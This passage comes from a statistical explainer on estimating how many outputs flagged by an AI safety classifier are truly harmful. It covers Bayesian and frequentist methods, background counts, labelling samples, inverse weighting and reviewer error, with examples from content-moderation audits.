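A second approach puts separate priors on h, the average number of harmful outputs that the classifier flags in a week, and g, the average number of harmless ones. If the two weekly counts are independent and Poisson, their total F is also Poisson, with average h + g. The harmful fraction is φ = h/(h + g). Gamma priors are the natural choice for h and g, and they rule out negative averages.

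This looks like a way to estimate φ from F alone, without any error rates, but it fails. Suppose the priors are Gamma(a₁, r) for h and Gamma(a₂, r) for g, with different shapes but the same rate, r. Leaving out constants, their product is

h^(a₁ − 1) × g^(a₂ − 1) × e^(−r(h + g)).

Now describe the same two unknowns by their total, T = h + g, and the harmful fraction, φ. Then h = φT and g = (1 − φ)T, and the change of variables multiplies the density by T. Collecting the terms gives

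[φ^(a₁ − 1) × (1 − φ)^(a₂ − 1)] × [T^(a₁ + a₂ − 1) × e^(−rT)].

The first bracket contains only φ and is a Beta(a₁, a₂) distribution. The second contains only T and is a Gamma(a₁ + a₂, r) distribution, so the prior treats φ and T as independent.

The probability of seeing F flags is T^F × e^(−T)/F!, which does not contain φ. Multiplying by it turns the second bracket into Gamma(a₁ + a₂ + F, r + 1) and leaves the first unchanged, so the posterior for φ is still Beta(a₁, a₂), whatever the value of F. Casadei and colleagues state that, for any number of Poisson sources, the total count is informative only about the sum of the averages, not their proportions.

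For example, if the priors are Gamma(9, 0.1) for h and Gamma(5, 0.1) for g, with averages of 90 and 50, then the prior for φ is Beta(9, 5), with an average of 64.3% and a 95% interval of 38.6% to 86.1%. Both stay the same whether the classifier raises 140 flags or 1,400, so an analyst who reported 64.3% would only be repeating the prior. The estimate of T does change, rising to nearly 1,300 after 1,400 flags.

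The proof works only if both priors have the same rate r. A Gamma(a, r) prior carries roughly the information of a flags counted over r earlier weeks, so a shared r means that the analyst has observed both kinds of flag for the same length of time. If the rates differ, the exponential term contains both φ and T and no longer separates. Suppose the analyst knows the background much better and uses Gamma(500, 10) for g, which has the same average of 50 but a standard deviation of only 2.2. The estimate of φ is still about 64% after 140 flags, but it rises to about 74% after 200. Harmless outputs are unlikely to have produced many of the extra 60 flags, so most of them are counted as harmful.

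Good outside knowledge of the signal could also separate the two, but harmless outputs are much easier to collect in bulk. Error-rate inversion also relies on outside knowledge of the background, since it assumes that 1,100 harmless outputs would produce 55 flags on average, a figure that comes from β and N rather than from F.

### A second count with no signal

Astronomers estimate the background with an *on/off measurement*. They point a telescope at a possible gamma-ray source and count photons, which gives the "on" count. They then point it at a patch of sky they believe has no source, which gives the "off" count. The on count contains background and any signal, while the off count contains only background. Knoetig describes equivalents in particle physics, such as counting events just outside the range of measurements where the signal should appear.

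The operator of a safety classifier can do the same with M outputs that people have confirmed as harmless, running them through the classifier and counting the k that it flags. All k flags are false positives, so the operator can use them to estimate the number of false positives in live traffic.

Casadei (2014), in *Objective Bayesian analysis of "on/off" measurements*, shows how to turn the off count into a prior. Starting from Jeffreys's prior for a Poisson average, a count of k gives the posterior Gamma(k + ½, 1) for the average off count. The live traffic contains a different number of harmless outputs, G, so the analyst rescales by the ratio R = M/G. The prior for g is then

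Gamma(k + ½, R),

with average (k + ½)/R. Running more known-harmless outputs increases both k and R, which narrows the prior. A flat starting prior would give k + 1 in place of k + ½, and *Analysis of cosmic ray data* reports that such choices barely change the background estimate.

The background can be above zero even when the off count is zero. Frühwirth and Mitaroff treat the case in which no simulated background event passes the test. With a flat prior, the estimated false-positive rate is 1/(M + 2), so the expected number of false positives in live traffic is about G/M. This is about the number the analyst would get by simple proportion if the classifier had flagged one of the M known-harmless outputs.

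Astronomers calculate R from viewing times and areas, but a classifier's operator does not know G, the number of harmless outputs, because finding it is part of the problem. When harm is rare, the total N is a good substitute for G. In Example B, using N gives an expected background of 1,000 instead of 999 and a harmful fraction φ of 8.2% instead of 8.3%. The error is larger in Example A, where one output in eleven is harmful. The expected background rises from 50 to 55, and the estimate of φ falls from 64.3% to 60.7%.

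When the substitution is safe, the operator can estimate φ without knowing the classifier's sensitivity, and so needs a large set of harmless outputs but no set of harmful ones. Knoetig mentions signal leaking into the off region as a possible source of error. The equivalent here is harmful outputs in the "known-harmless" set, which would add flags, inflate the background estimate and make the estimate of φ too low.

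### The posterior as a mixture

With a Gamma(a₁, r₁) prior for h and a Gamma(a₂, r₂) prior for g, the posterior is no longer a single gamma distribution. The probability of F flags contains (h + g)^F, which expands into F + 1 terms. Each term has the form h^j × g^(F − j), for j from 0 to F, and corresponds to a split of the flags into j harmful and F − j harmless.

For any one split, the calculation is simple, because the analyst can update h with j counts and g with F − j counts. The posterior for h is then Gamma(a₁ + j, r₁ + 1). Nobody knows the split, so the full posterior for h is a weighted average of these F + 1 gamma distributions, which is called a *finite mixture*. Integrating over h and g gives the weights. The weight for j harmful flags is proportional to

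[F!/(j! (F − j)!)] × Γ(a₁ + j) × Γ(a₂ + F − j) × [(1 + r₂)/(1 + r₁)]^j,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions (Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers). Prosper and Loparco and Mazziotta derive versions of this sum for flat and similar priors.

Each weight is also the posterior probability that exactly j of the F flagged outputs are harmful, so the weights give the posterior distribution of the realised fraction. They also agree with the earlier proof. When the two rates are equal, the last factor is 1 for every j, so the rates drop out of the formula. When the background has the higher rate, the last factor increases with j.

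Suppose, for example, that a classifier raises five flags in a week. The operator runs twice that week's number of outputs through it, all known to be harmless, and gets two flags, so the background should be about one flag a week. Flat starting priors give a₁ = 1, r₁ = 0, a₂ = 3 and r₂ = 2. Each extra harmful output then contributes a factor of 3. The table compares the result with the estimate from the five flags alone under two identical Gamma(1, r) priors.

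| Harmful outputs among the five | Five flags alone | With the second count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 11.2% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 30.2% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 30.2% |

Without the second count, every split is equally likely. With it, the average is 3.6 harmful outputs out of five, or 72%.

The same calculation works for larger counts. Suppose the operator in Example B runs 200,000 known-harmless outputs through the classifier, and it flags 2,000 of them. With a flat prior on h, the posterior gives about 90 harmful outputs among the 1,089 flagged, with a standard deviation of about 37. Even if the operator knew the background average exactly, the standard deviation would still be about 31, because the number of false positives varies by chance.

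Loparco and Mazziotta use priors for h proportional to h^(−α), where a larger α favours smaller signals, and show that the only restriction is that α must be below 1. The term with j = 0 covers the case where every flag is false. The data can never rule out this case, so a prior with infinite weight near h = 0 would still have infinite weight there after the update.

### A published example with 17 counts

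Casadei and colleagues work through an example in which scientists test a possibly radioactive object in a new laboratory. Before bringing the object in, they measure the background twice, for the same length of time, and get 9 and 12 counts. Starting from Jeffreys's prior, the first measurement gives Gamma(9.5, 1) for the average background. The second updates this to Gamma(21.5, 2), which has a mean of 10.75 and a standard deviation of 2.3. They then bring in the object, measure for the same length of time again, and get 17 counts.

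Simple subtraction gives a signal of 6.25. The published posterior peaks at 5.75, with a median of 6.6 and a mean of 7.0. Its central 68.3% interval runs from 3.0 to 11.0, and there is a 95% probability that the signal is below 14.2. This 95% upper bound is more than double the mean, so 17 counts give only a rough estimate of the signal.

To get these figures, Casadei and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single gamma distribution, shifted by 10.75 and cut off at zero. This treats the background as exactly 10.75. The full mixture with a flat prior on the signal has an average of 7.8. The increase comes partly from the flat prior, which gives more weight to large signals, and partly from letting the background vary.

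The mixture's weights also give the probability of each possible split of the 17 counts between the object and the background. On average, 6.8 counts come from the object, with a 95% interval of 0 to 13. If the counts were 17 flagged outputs, the estimated harmful fraction of those outputs would be about 40%, with a 95% interval of 0 to 76%.

The mixture's weights give a 3% chance that none of the 17 counts came from the object. This calculation assumes that the object emits something, because a continuous prior gives zero probability to a signal of exactly zero. The 3% is therefore not the probability that the object emits nothing.

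Nosek and Nosková (2016), in *On Bayesian analysis of on-off measurements*, put independent gamma priors on the average on count and the average off count, without assuming that a signal exists. They then calculate the probability that the on average is no higher than the background. Their formula uses the same relationship between gamma and Beta distributions as the proof above, so a rate shared by the two priors cancels out. With Jeffreys's priors, the probability in this example is 7%.

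Knoetig instead treats "background only" as a separate hypothesis with a prior probability of one half, which gives 14%. Knoetig sets the relative weights of the two hypotheses by assuming that zero counts in both regions would leave their probabilities unchanged. Casadei finds this assumption questionable, because one could argue that an empty on region should make a source less likely.

The 3% is the chance that none of this week's flagged outputs was harmful, assuming that the system sometimes produces harmful outputs. The 14% is the chance that the system never produces them. A safety team should decide which of these it wants to know.

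### The number of signal events in the sample

Other features of the flagged items can help estimate how many are really harmful, which the total count alone cannot determine. D'Agostini's *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples* considers astronomers who see 12 galaxies in a small region of sky, 9 of them blue. Some belong to a cluster the astronomers want to study, and the others are background galaxies that lie in the same direction. The astronomers expect 4 background galaxies on average and know what share of background galaxies are blue. They do not know how many of the 12 belong to the cluster or what share of the cluster is blue.

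For each possible number of cluster galaxies, D'Agostini multiplies the Poisson probability of getting the remaining number of background galaxies by the probability of seeing 9 blue galaxies in total, averaged over a flat prior for the cluster's blue share. The result is a posterior for the number of cluster galaxies in the sample. D'Agostini then uses those probabilities to weight gamma distributions for the cluster's long-run average, which gives a mixture like the one above.

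Including the galaxies' colours changes the estimate. If 75% of background galaxies are blue, the posterior average is 7.5 cluster galaxies out of 12, and the probability that at least 8 belong to the cluster is 54%. If only 25% of background galaxies are blue, the average rises to 8.8 and the probability to 84%. Nine of the 12 galaxies are blue, which would be surprising if many of the 12 came from a mostly non-blue background, so the calculation assigns more of the 12 to the cluster.

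A safety team could use the topic of each flagged output in the same way. Suppose a run of known-harmless outputs shows that a quarter of false positives concern chemistry, and 9 of this week's 12 flags concern chemistry. If the team expects 4 false positives, then before anyone reads the flagged outputs, D'Agostini's calculation would give an average of 8.8 harmful outputs among the 12.

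## The estimate from labelling a sample of flagged outputs

A safety team can measure the harmful fraction directly by reading some of the flagged outputs, which the earlier estimates don't require. Reviewers label a random sample of the flagged outputs as harmful or harmless and use the harmful share as the estimate. They don't need to know the classifier's error rates, the prevalence of harm or the number of outputs screened.

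The main advantage is that the labels come from the flagged set itself rather than from a calibration set that may not match live traffic. A small sample can also be more precise than error-rate inversion. In Example B, inversion left a standard error of 2.9 percentage points on the realised fraction, and labelling about 80 of the 1,089 flags would match that. In Example A, matching inversion's precision would take 53 labels out of 140 flags.

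*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to use human labels to measure how often a language model answers correctly. People can label a random sample of its answers, or they can calibrate a second model that then judges all the answers. Eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs. Calibrating the judge needed fewer human labels than labelling a random sample in only 6 pairs, and in none on a second test that included images. The comparison favoured the judge because it left out the cost of running it and of finding calibration examples.

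Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company labels samples of the posts it has acted against and reports the share of those actions that were correct, with a 95% range. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), that share averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. In the EU, platforms are legally required to give the accuracy, precision and recall (sensitivity) of their automated moderation, overall and by language, in standardised reports, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026).

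### Reading 200 flags in Example B

Suppose reviewers label m flagged outputs and find k harmful ones. A Beta(a, b) prior on φ updates just as the earlier prior on the flagged share did, giving the posterior

Beta(a + k, b + m − k).

Because the prior is on φ itself, this posterior, unlike the earlier one, cannot include negative values of φ.

Suppose 17 of the 200 labelled outputs in Example B (8.5%) are harmful. A uniform prior then gives a Beta(18, 184) posterior, with a mean of 8.9% and a 95% credible interval of 5.4% to 13.2%.

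The usual frequentist counterpart is the *Wilson interval*. It contains every value of φ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the sample share, where the standard error is the one that this value of φ would produce. With p for the sample share and z for 1.96, the interval is

(mp + z²/2)/(m + z²) ± [z/(m + z²)] × √(mp(1 − p) + z²/4).

For 17 out of 200, the Wilson interval is 9.3% plus or minus 3.9 points, or 5.4% to 13.2%. O'Neill (2021) proves in *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* that this interval never extends below 0 or above 100%. The simpler interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 estimated standard errors, can extend past either limit.

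These intervals are for the long-run fraction. For the realised fraction, the team already knows the labels of 200 outputs and is uncertain only about the other 889. Write U for the number of unlabelled outputs, and a′ and b′ for the two parameters of the posterior. The probability that exactly u of the unlabelled outputs are harmful is

[U!/(u! (U − u)!)] × B(a′ + u, b′ + U − u)/B(a′, b′),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the area under a Beta curve equal 1. This is the *beta-binomial distribution*, an average of binomial distributions over the posterior for φ. Here u has an average of 79 and a standard deviation of 19.7. Uncertainty about φ alone would give a standard deviation of 17.8, and chance alone would give 8.5. Adding the 17 known cases gives an average of 96 harmful outputs in the whole flagged set, with a 95% interval of about 62 to 138, or 5.7% to 12.7%.

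Frequentists get almost the same answer from a *finite-population correction*, which allows for the sample being a sizeable part of the set. O'Neill's version replaces m in the Wilson formula with an effective sample size of m(F − 1)/(F − m). The 200 labels then count as 245, and the interval is 5.6% to 12.7%. For the unlabelled outputs alone, O'Neill uses an effective sample size of m(F − m)/(F − 1), which is 163 here and gives an interval of 5.1% to 13.8%. This second interval would suit a team that has already dealt with the outputs it labelled and wants to know what share of the rest is harmful.

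The table shows the standard error for different numbers of labels in Example B, if 8.5% of them are harmful each time.

| Outputs labelled | Long-run fraction | Realised fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 points | 2.7 points |
| 200 | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 500 | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| 1,089 (all) | 0.8 points | 0 |

As more of the flagged outputs are labelled, the error in the estimated harmful fraction of that batch (the realised fraction) shrinks, reaching zero when all of them are labelled. The long-run fraction is still uncertain at that point because it is estimated from a single batch.

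### A sample with no harmful outputs

Suppose instead that none of the 200 labelled outputs is harmful. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(1, 201), and there is a 95% probability that φ is below 1 − 0.05^(1/201), or 1.5%. The rule of three, a common shortcut, gives the same figure by dividing 3 by the sample size. The upper end of the Wilson interval is higher, at 1.9%, mainly because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% above its upper end rather than 5%.

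Finding no harmful outputs in the sample doesn't show that the whole flagged set is harmless. With the uniform prior, the chance that the other 889 outputs are all harmless is only 18%, and the 95% upper limit is 14 harmful outputs. The 18% depends heavily on the prior, under which the chance that the whole set was harmless was only 1 in 1,090 before anyone read the sample.

### When reviewers read the highest scores first

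Most classifiers produce a score, and reviewers often start with the highest-scoring flags. This finds harm quickly, but the harmful share of what they read then overestimates φ, an error statisticians call *verification bias*. Suppose the 200 highest-scoring flags in Example B include 54 of the 90 harmful outputs. Reviewers who read those 200 would find 27% harmful, more than three times the true figure of 8.3%.

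Choi and colleagues work out what one can conclude from such labels without assuming anything about the unread outputs. Anywhere from none to all 889 of those outputs could be harmful, so φ could be anywhere from 5% to 87%. If the team assumes that lower-scoring flags are no more likely to be harmful than higher-scoring ones, the upper limit falls to 27%.

The remedy is to give every flagged output a known chance of selection. For example, reviewers could read a random 100 of the 200 high-scoring flags and a random 100 of the other 889. They would expect to find about 27 harmful outputs in the first group and 4 in the second. The raw share is 31 out of 200, or 15.5%. *Inverse weighting* corrects this by dividing each label by that output's probability of selection. Each high-scoring output in the sample then counts as 2 and each of the others as 8.89, so the estimated number of harmful outputs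 is 27 × 2 + 4 × 8.89, or about 90, which is 8.2% of the 1,089 flags.

The scores don't have to be accurate for this to work, since they serve only to divide the outputs into groups. They do affect precision, as does the number of labels in each group. In a simulation by Choi and colleagues, 200 labels estimated a model's accuracy with a typical error of 4.6 points when each group got the same number, but 2.5 points when larger groups got more. The most efficient rule is *Neyman allocation*, which divides the labels in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. In Example B, that means about 67 high-scoring flags and 133 others. The standard error is 1.5 points, compared with 1.8 for a simple random sample of 200. The rule requires a rough idea of each group's harmful share, which a small pilot sample can provide. (Prediction-powered inference goes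 further by also using the classifier's verdicts on the unlabelled outputs.)

One audit shows the drawback of spreading labels evenly. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied add-ons for AI agents called skills. The researchers' scanner looked for pairs of skills that were harmless separately but dangerous together, such as one that reads files and another that sends data over the internet. It recorded 78,878 hits across 10 patterns of risk, and the researchers checked 20 from each. Of the checked hits, 19.5% were real risks, or 18.2% after weighting each pattern by its number of hits.

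The two figures are close, but the second has a wide 95% interval, from 11.3% to 27.4%. One pattern accounted for 43% of all hits, and its estimate depended on only 20 labels, 2 of them real risks. A simple random sample of 200 hits would have given an interval of roughly 13% to 24%. Equal samples from each pattern are better for comparing patterns but poor for estimating the total.

### Appeals and user reports

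Inverse weighting does not work for appeals, because nobody knows each user's probability of appealing. People are probably more likely to contest a decision they believe is wrong, and some never appeal.

Published reversal rates are much higher than the error rates from random samples. Meta's sampling implies that about 9% of its enforcement actions on Facebook are mistakes. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that platforms in the EU reversed about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested with them. Appeals Centre Europe, which rules on disputes between EU users and platforms, overturned 52% of the removals it could review between April 2025 and March 2026. These figures cover different platforms and periods, but selection alone could explain a gap this large.

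*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) argues that appeals are useful for bounding a platform's errors, not for estimating them. If appeals led the operator in Example B to reverse 60 flags, at least 60 of the 1,089 were wrong by the operator's own standards, so φ is at most 94.5%. This bound is correct but of little use when the true figure is 8.3%. Each confirmed user report, by contrast, raises the minimum number of harmful outputs.

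An operator can still use appealed flags in an estimate by treating them as a separate group. If reviewers read all of them and a random sample of the other flags, the selection probabilities are all known again.

### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses inverse weighting every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) built the system for the company and describe it in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. It measures prevalence as the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given policy, so it samples from everything users saw, including content that no classifier flagged.

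An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The system adds a small constant to every score so that no item has a zero chance, and it gives items without a score the day's median. To estimate prevalence, it weights each sampled item by its views divided by its probability of selection. The views cancel, leaving a weight inversely proportional to the score. An item with a score of 0.1 therefore counts about nine times as much as one with a score of 0.9.

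A language model labels the sampled items, using instructions that policy experts have reviewed. Pinterest tests the model against the majority vote of three people before launching a measurement for a new policy. After launch, Pinterest keeps sending a random subsample to human reviewers.

Over a year of daily runs at Pinterest, using the risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. The system typically labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each area, enough to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to the average. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders cannot check them.

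Finding eleven times as many violations improves the estimate's precision less than collecting eleven times as many labels would. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the scores raised the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval 46% narrower, about the same narrowing as 3.4 times as many labels would give. Raising the scores to the fourth power increased the violating share to 20%, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores because a few low-scoring items had such large weights that they dominated the estimate.

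When the researchers made the simulated scores much less accurate, the interval widened by 63% but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. Poor scores therefore make this method less precise without biasing it.

### When the labels are wrong

Inverse weighting corrects for which items the reviewers read, but not for mistakes in their labels. As with a classifier, false positives distort the estimate most when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues consider a labeller with 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, when 0.1% of views are of violating content. In a million views, the labeller would correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 violating views and wrongly flag 999 of the others. The reported prevalence would be 0.19%, almost double the true prevalence.

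Missed violations could lower this estimate by at most 10%, but the relative error from false positives grows without limit as violations become rarer. Pinterest therefore writes its instructions for the labeller mainly to reduce false positives. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction if the labeller's false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. If prevalence suddenly appears to rise, the team labels the same items again and asks experts to check the violations that most affect the estimate.

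Harm is much more common in a flagged set, so the same labeller would give a far more accurate estimate there. In Example B, it would give a harmful fraction of 7.5% instead of the true 8.3%. But its false-positive rate would probably be higher than 0.1%, because the harmless outputs in a flagged set are the ones similar enough to harmful outputs for the classifier to flag. At Pinterest, experts usually find that the labeller's false positives are borderline cases. A team should therefore measure its reviewers' error rates on flagged outputs rather than on ordinary traffic.

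Suppose a human reviewer has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate on flagged outputs. In Example B, this reviewer would label 81 of the 90 harmful outputs as harmful, along with about 50 of the 999 harmless ones. The reported fraction would be 131 out of 1,089, or 12%, when the true fraction is about 8%. Labelling every flagged output instead of a sample would not remove this error.

If the reviewer's error rates are known, the team can correct for them as it would for a classifier's. The corrected estimate is (0.12 − 0.05)/0.85, or 8.2%, which differs from 8.3% only because of rounding. Choi and colleagues derive this correction for samples divided into groups. The correction removes the bias but increases the random error, so 200 labels from this reviewer give an estimate about as precise as 104 from a perfect one.

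Another option is to use more reviewers. Meta sometimes has two people label an item, with a third to settle disagreements, which gives the same verdict as a majority vote of three. If three reviewers like the one above made mistakes independently, their majority vote would have a sensitivity of 97.2% and a false-positive rate of 0.7%, and would give an estimate of 8.7%. In practice, reviewers tend to disagree with the experts on the same ambiguous cases, so the gain is likely to be smaller.

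Pinterest tested this in two policy areas. Compared with a single human reviewer, a majority vote of three people had a sensitivity about 3 points higher and a false-positive rate 1 to 2 points lower. A majority vote of three language models had a sensitivity 5.0 points lower than the single reviewer's in one area and 0.4 points lower in the other. Individual models varied more. In the first area, Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 points below the human reviewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 4 points above.

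Changes in how reviewers work can also look like changes in the content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this to better reviewer training and new review procedures. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave largely the same explanation for several earlier increases.

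The machine's verdict may also influence reviewers. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* used *blind labelling*, in which people record their judgment before seeing the classifier's. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the human reviewer could see the verdicts of two language models. The models agreed on 159 of the 200 hits, and the reviewer upheld them every time. The models may have been right in all 159 cases, but the audit's design cannot rule out that the reviewer deferred to them.

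Some items are impossible to label. In *VERDICT*, Guan, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a chemist check the output of software that reads molecular structures from images. In one group of 200, the chemist marked 183 correct, 8 wrong and 9 impossible to score. The precision is 95.8% if the 9 are left out and 91.5% if they are counted as wrong, so a team that leaves out undecided cases should report how many there were.

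### Precision by label on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network, publishes its moderation decisions, so outsiders can audit them. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, collected 10.7 million labels that the service applied to posts in 2025. They sampled 1,000 posts, about 111 for each of nine types of harm. Two of the researchers judged whether each post was safe or unsafe, and a third settled disagreements. A post counted as correctly labelled if the majority judged it unsafe, even if they would have chosen a different label.

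| Label | Applied mainly by | Share of the nine labels in 2025 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | Software | 70.9% | 100% |
| Sexual | Software | 21.6% | 85.6% |
| Nudity | Software | 2.6% | 93.7% |
| Rude | People | 2.1% | 50.9% |
| Sexual-figurative (art) | People | 1.3% | 95.5% |
| Graphic media | Software | 0.9% | 80.2% |
| Intolerant | People | 0.4% | 66.7% |
| Threat | People | 0.1% | 89.2% |
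| Self-harm | Software | 0.1% | 91.9% |

Singh and colleagues judged 83.7% of the 1,000 sampled posts unsafe and report this as the overall precision. That figure gives every label about the same weight, although Bluesky applied the porn label more than 600 times as often as the threat label. Weighting each label by its frequency gives about 95%, or about 96% for the five automated labels alone. The porn label has by far the most influence on the weighted estimate, and even 111 correct posts out of 111 would be consistent with an error rate of 2.6% for that label. At that rate, the overall weighted estimate would be about 93%.

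The low precision for "rude" may partly reflect the annotators' errors. They saw each post on its own, but 97% of the posts with this label were replies, and the annotators often noted that they needed more context. Across all labels, they agreed with Bluesky on 90.9% of original posts but only 71.5% of replies.

The researchers also annotated 1,000 random posts from the whole network to see what Bluesky had missed. They judged 27 to be unsafe, and Bluesky had labelled 6 of those, a sensitivity of 22%. Sensitivity could not have been estimated from labelled posts alone. Those 6 were the only posts in the sample that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, too few for a useful estimate of precision.

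## How far the Bayesian and frequentist answers differ

An operator who works from known error rates must choose between the frequentist formula and a Bayesian posterior, and a Bayesian must also choose a prior. These choices make almost no difference in a batch like Example A, but they matter when the classifier raises only a few more flags than expected from false positives alone.

### Four priors on 100,000 simulated batches

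Frühwirth and Mitaroff compared priors by simulating 100,000 batches like Example A. For each batch they calculated the posterior average number of harmful outputs, then subtracted the actual number. They summarised these errors with two measures. The bias is the average error. The *root-mean-square error* is the square root of the average squared error, and it measures the typical size of an error in either direction.

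Haldane's prior reproduces the unbiased frequentist estimate, while the other priors add a small bias. The informative prior, which puts the flagged share at 15%, give or take 5 points, has the largest bias but also the smallest root-mean-square error. The table gives these biases and errors for Example A, along with the posterior average of φ for a batch with 140 flags.

| Prior | Bias (outputs) | Root-mean-square error (outputs) | Average φ |
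|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 0 | 8.84 | 64.0% |
| Jeffreys | 0.4 | 8.85 | 64.1% |
| Uniform | 0.9 | 8.87 | 64.2% |
| Informative | 1.3 | 8.56 | 64.4% |

The largest bias is only a tenth of the estimate's standard deviation of 13. The averages for φ differ by 0.4 points, compared with a standard error of 3.3 points.

The informative prior has the smallest error because it counts as 50 extra outputs. It moves every estimate 4.3% of the way (50/1,150) towards 129 harmful outputs, the number that a flagged share of 15% would imply. This raises the average slightly but also brings the estimates closer together, which affects the error more.

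The gain is only 3%, and it depends on the prior being roughly right. A prior with the same weight would improve on the frequentist estimate only if its mean for the flagged share were between about 8% and 17% (the true share is 12.7%). An analyst who expected 30%, give or take 5 points, would overestimate the number of harmful outputs by about 16 on average and double the root-mean-square error.

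### A small excess of flags

In Example B, replacing Haldane's prior with the uniform prior adds about one harmful output to an estimate of 100 with a standard deviation of 37. The choice of prior matters more in Example C, where 109 flags give a frequentist estimate of 10.1 harmful outputs. The table's last column shows the estimate after the analyst rules out negative prevalence.

| Prior | Posterior below β | Estimated harmful outputs | After ruling out negative prevalence |
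|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 20% | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| Jeffreys | 18% | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| Uniform | 17% | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Informative prior from A | 6% | 17.9 | 19.4 |

The last row shows that a prior can have a large effect even when its weight is tiny. The informative prior from Example A counts as only 50 outputs, compared with 10,000 real ones, but it raises the estimate from 10 to 18. The estimate depends on the number of flags above the 100 expected from false positives. That excess is only 9 flags, and the prior adds 7.5 more. An analyst should therefore compare the flags that a prior adds with the excess, not with the size of the batch.

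### Ruling out negative prevalence

A Bayesian can rule out negative prevalence by giving flagged shares below β zero prior probability, which cuts off the lower end of the posterior and scales up the rest. In Example C with Haldane's prior, this raises the estimated harmful count from 10.1 to 14.0 and the average of φ from 7.5% to 10.7%. In Example B, it removes about 0.3% of the posterior and raises the estimated harmful count by less than 0.5.

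The cut also breaks exact conjugacy. The analyst can still update by adding the new counts to the two parameters, but the result is a Beta curve with one end missing, not a Beta distribution. The simple formulas for the mean and standard deviation no longer apply, so the analyst has to compute both numerically.

The true average over many batches like C is 10 harmful outputs per batch. The table compares three ways of estimating it, the last of which uses Haldane's prior.

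| Estimate | Bias | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Frequentist, negatives kept | 0 | 11.7 |
| Frequentist, negatives replaced by zero | about +1 | about 10 |
| Bayesian, with the cut | about +5 | about 9 |

The Bayesian estimate has the smallest typical error for a single batch. But an operator who added up 52 weekly Bayesian estimates would overstate the year's true total of about 520 harmful outputs by about 270. The sum of the weekly frequentist estimates would have a standard deviation of about 84, because random errors partly cancel over the year. A Bayesian should pool the year's flags first and then make the cut once.

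### Frequentist options at the boundary

Frequentists disagree about what to report when a count falls below the expected background. Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, compares several methods for a Poisson count with a known average background and recommends reporting the count minus the background, even when the result is negative. Porter acknowledges that replacing negative results with zero reduces the average squared error. But readers can make that replacement themselves if they have the negative value, and they cannot recover it from a reported zero.

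Cousins, who co-developed the Feldman–Cousins method described below, objected to a draft of the paper, arguing that frequentist statistics can support conclusions about the true value and that analysts should not calculate how well the data fit a physically impossible value. Porter replies that frequentist statistics only describe a measurement, so a negative result is not a claim about the true signal, and that conclusions about the signal require degrees of belief.

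The disagreement also affects intervals. Suppose a batch like C has 80 flags, when false positives alone should produce 100. The ordinary 95% upper limit is the largest average that would give 80 or fewer flags at least 5% of the time. That average is 96.4, which is 3.6 less than false positives alone should produce, so no possible value for the number of harmful flags is within the limit.

Particle physicists have two common ways around this:

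- The *Feldman–Cousins method* compares each possible signal with the best-fitting signal that is not negative. Its intervals are never negative or empty. After an unusually low count, however, they can be very short, which Porter criticises for suggesting more precision than the experiment had.
- The *CLs method* takes the probability of so few flags with a given signal and divides it by the probability with background alone. It excludes signals for which this ratio is below 5%. With 80 flags, the upper limit is 11.3 harmful flags.

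A Bayesian with a flat prior on the signal would also get 11.3. Comparing Porter's formulas for the two methods shows that, with this prior, the posterior probability that the signal exceeds a given value equals the CLs ratio. The two schools therefore get the same limit but interpret it differently. By frequentist standards the CLs limit is conservative, because when the true signal is small, the limit lies above it more than 95% of the time.

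### Testing whether there is any signal

An operator may first want to know whether a batch contains any harmful outputs. *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis* (Babenov and Satunin, 2026) compares four tests for this kind of question, using the on/off design, in which only the on count can contain signal.

The frequentist test was the *Li–Ma test*, which Li and Ma published for gamma-ray astronomy in 1983. It compares how well the two counts fit background alone with how well they fit the best estimate of signal plus background, then converts the comparison into a p-value using a theorem that holds for large counts. The three Bayesian tests report a signal when the posterior probability that the average on count exceeds the background is above 95%. They differ only in their priors for the two averages. The flat prior is constant, Jeffreys's prior is proportional to 1/√λ for an average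 λ, and the *scale-invariant* prior is proportional to 1/λ.

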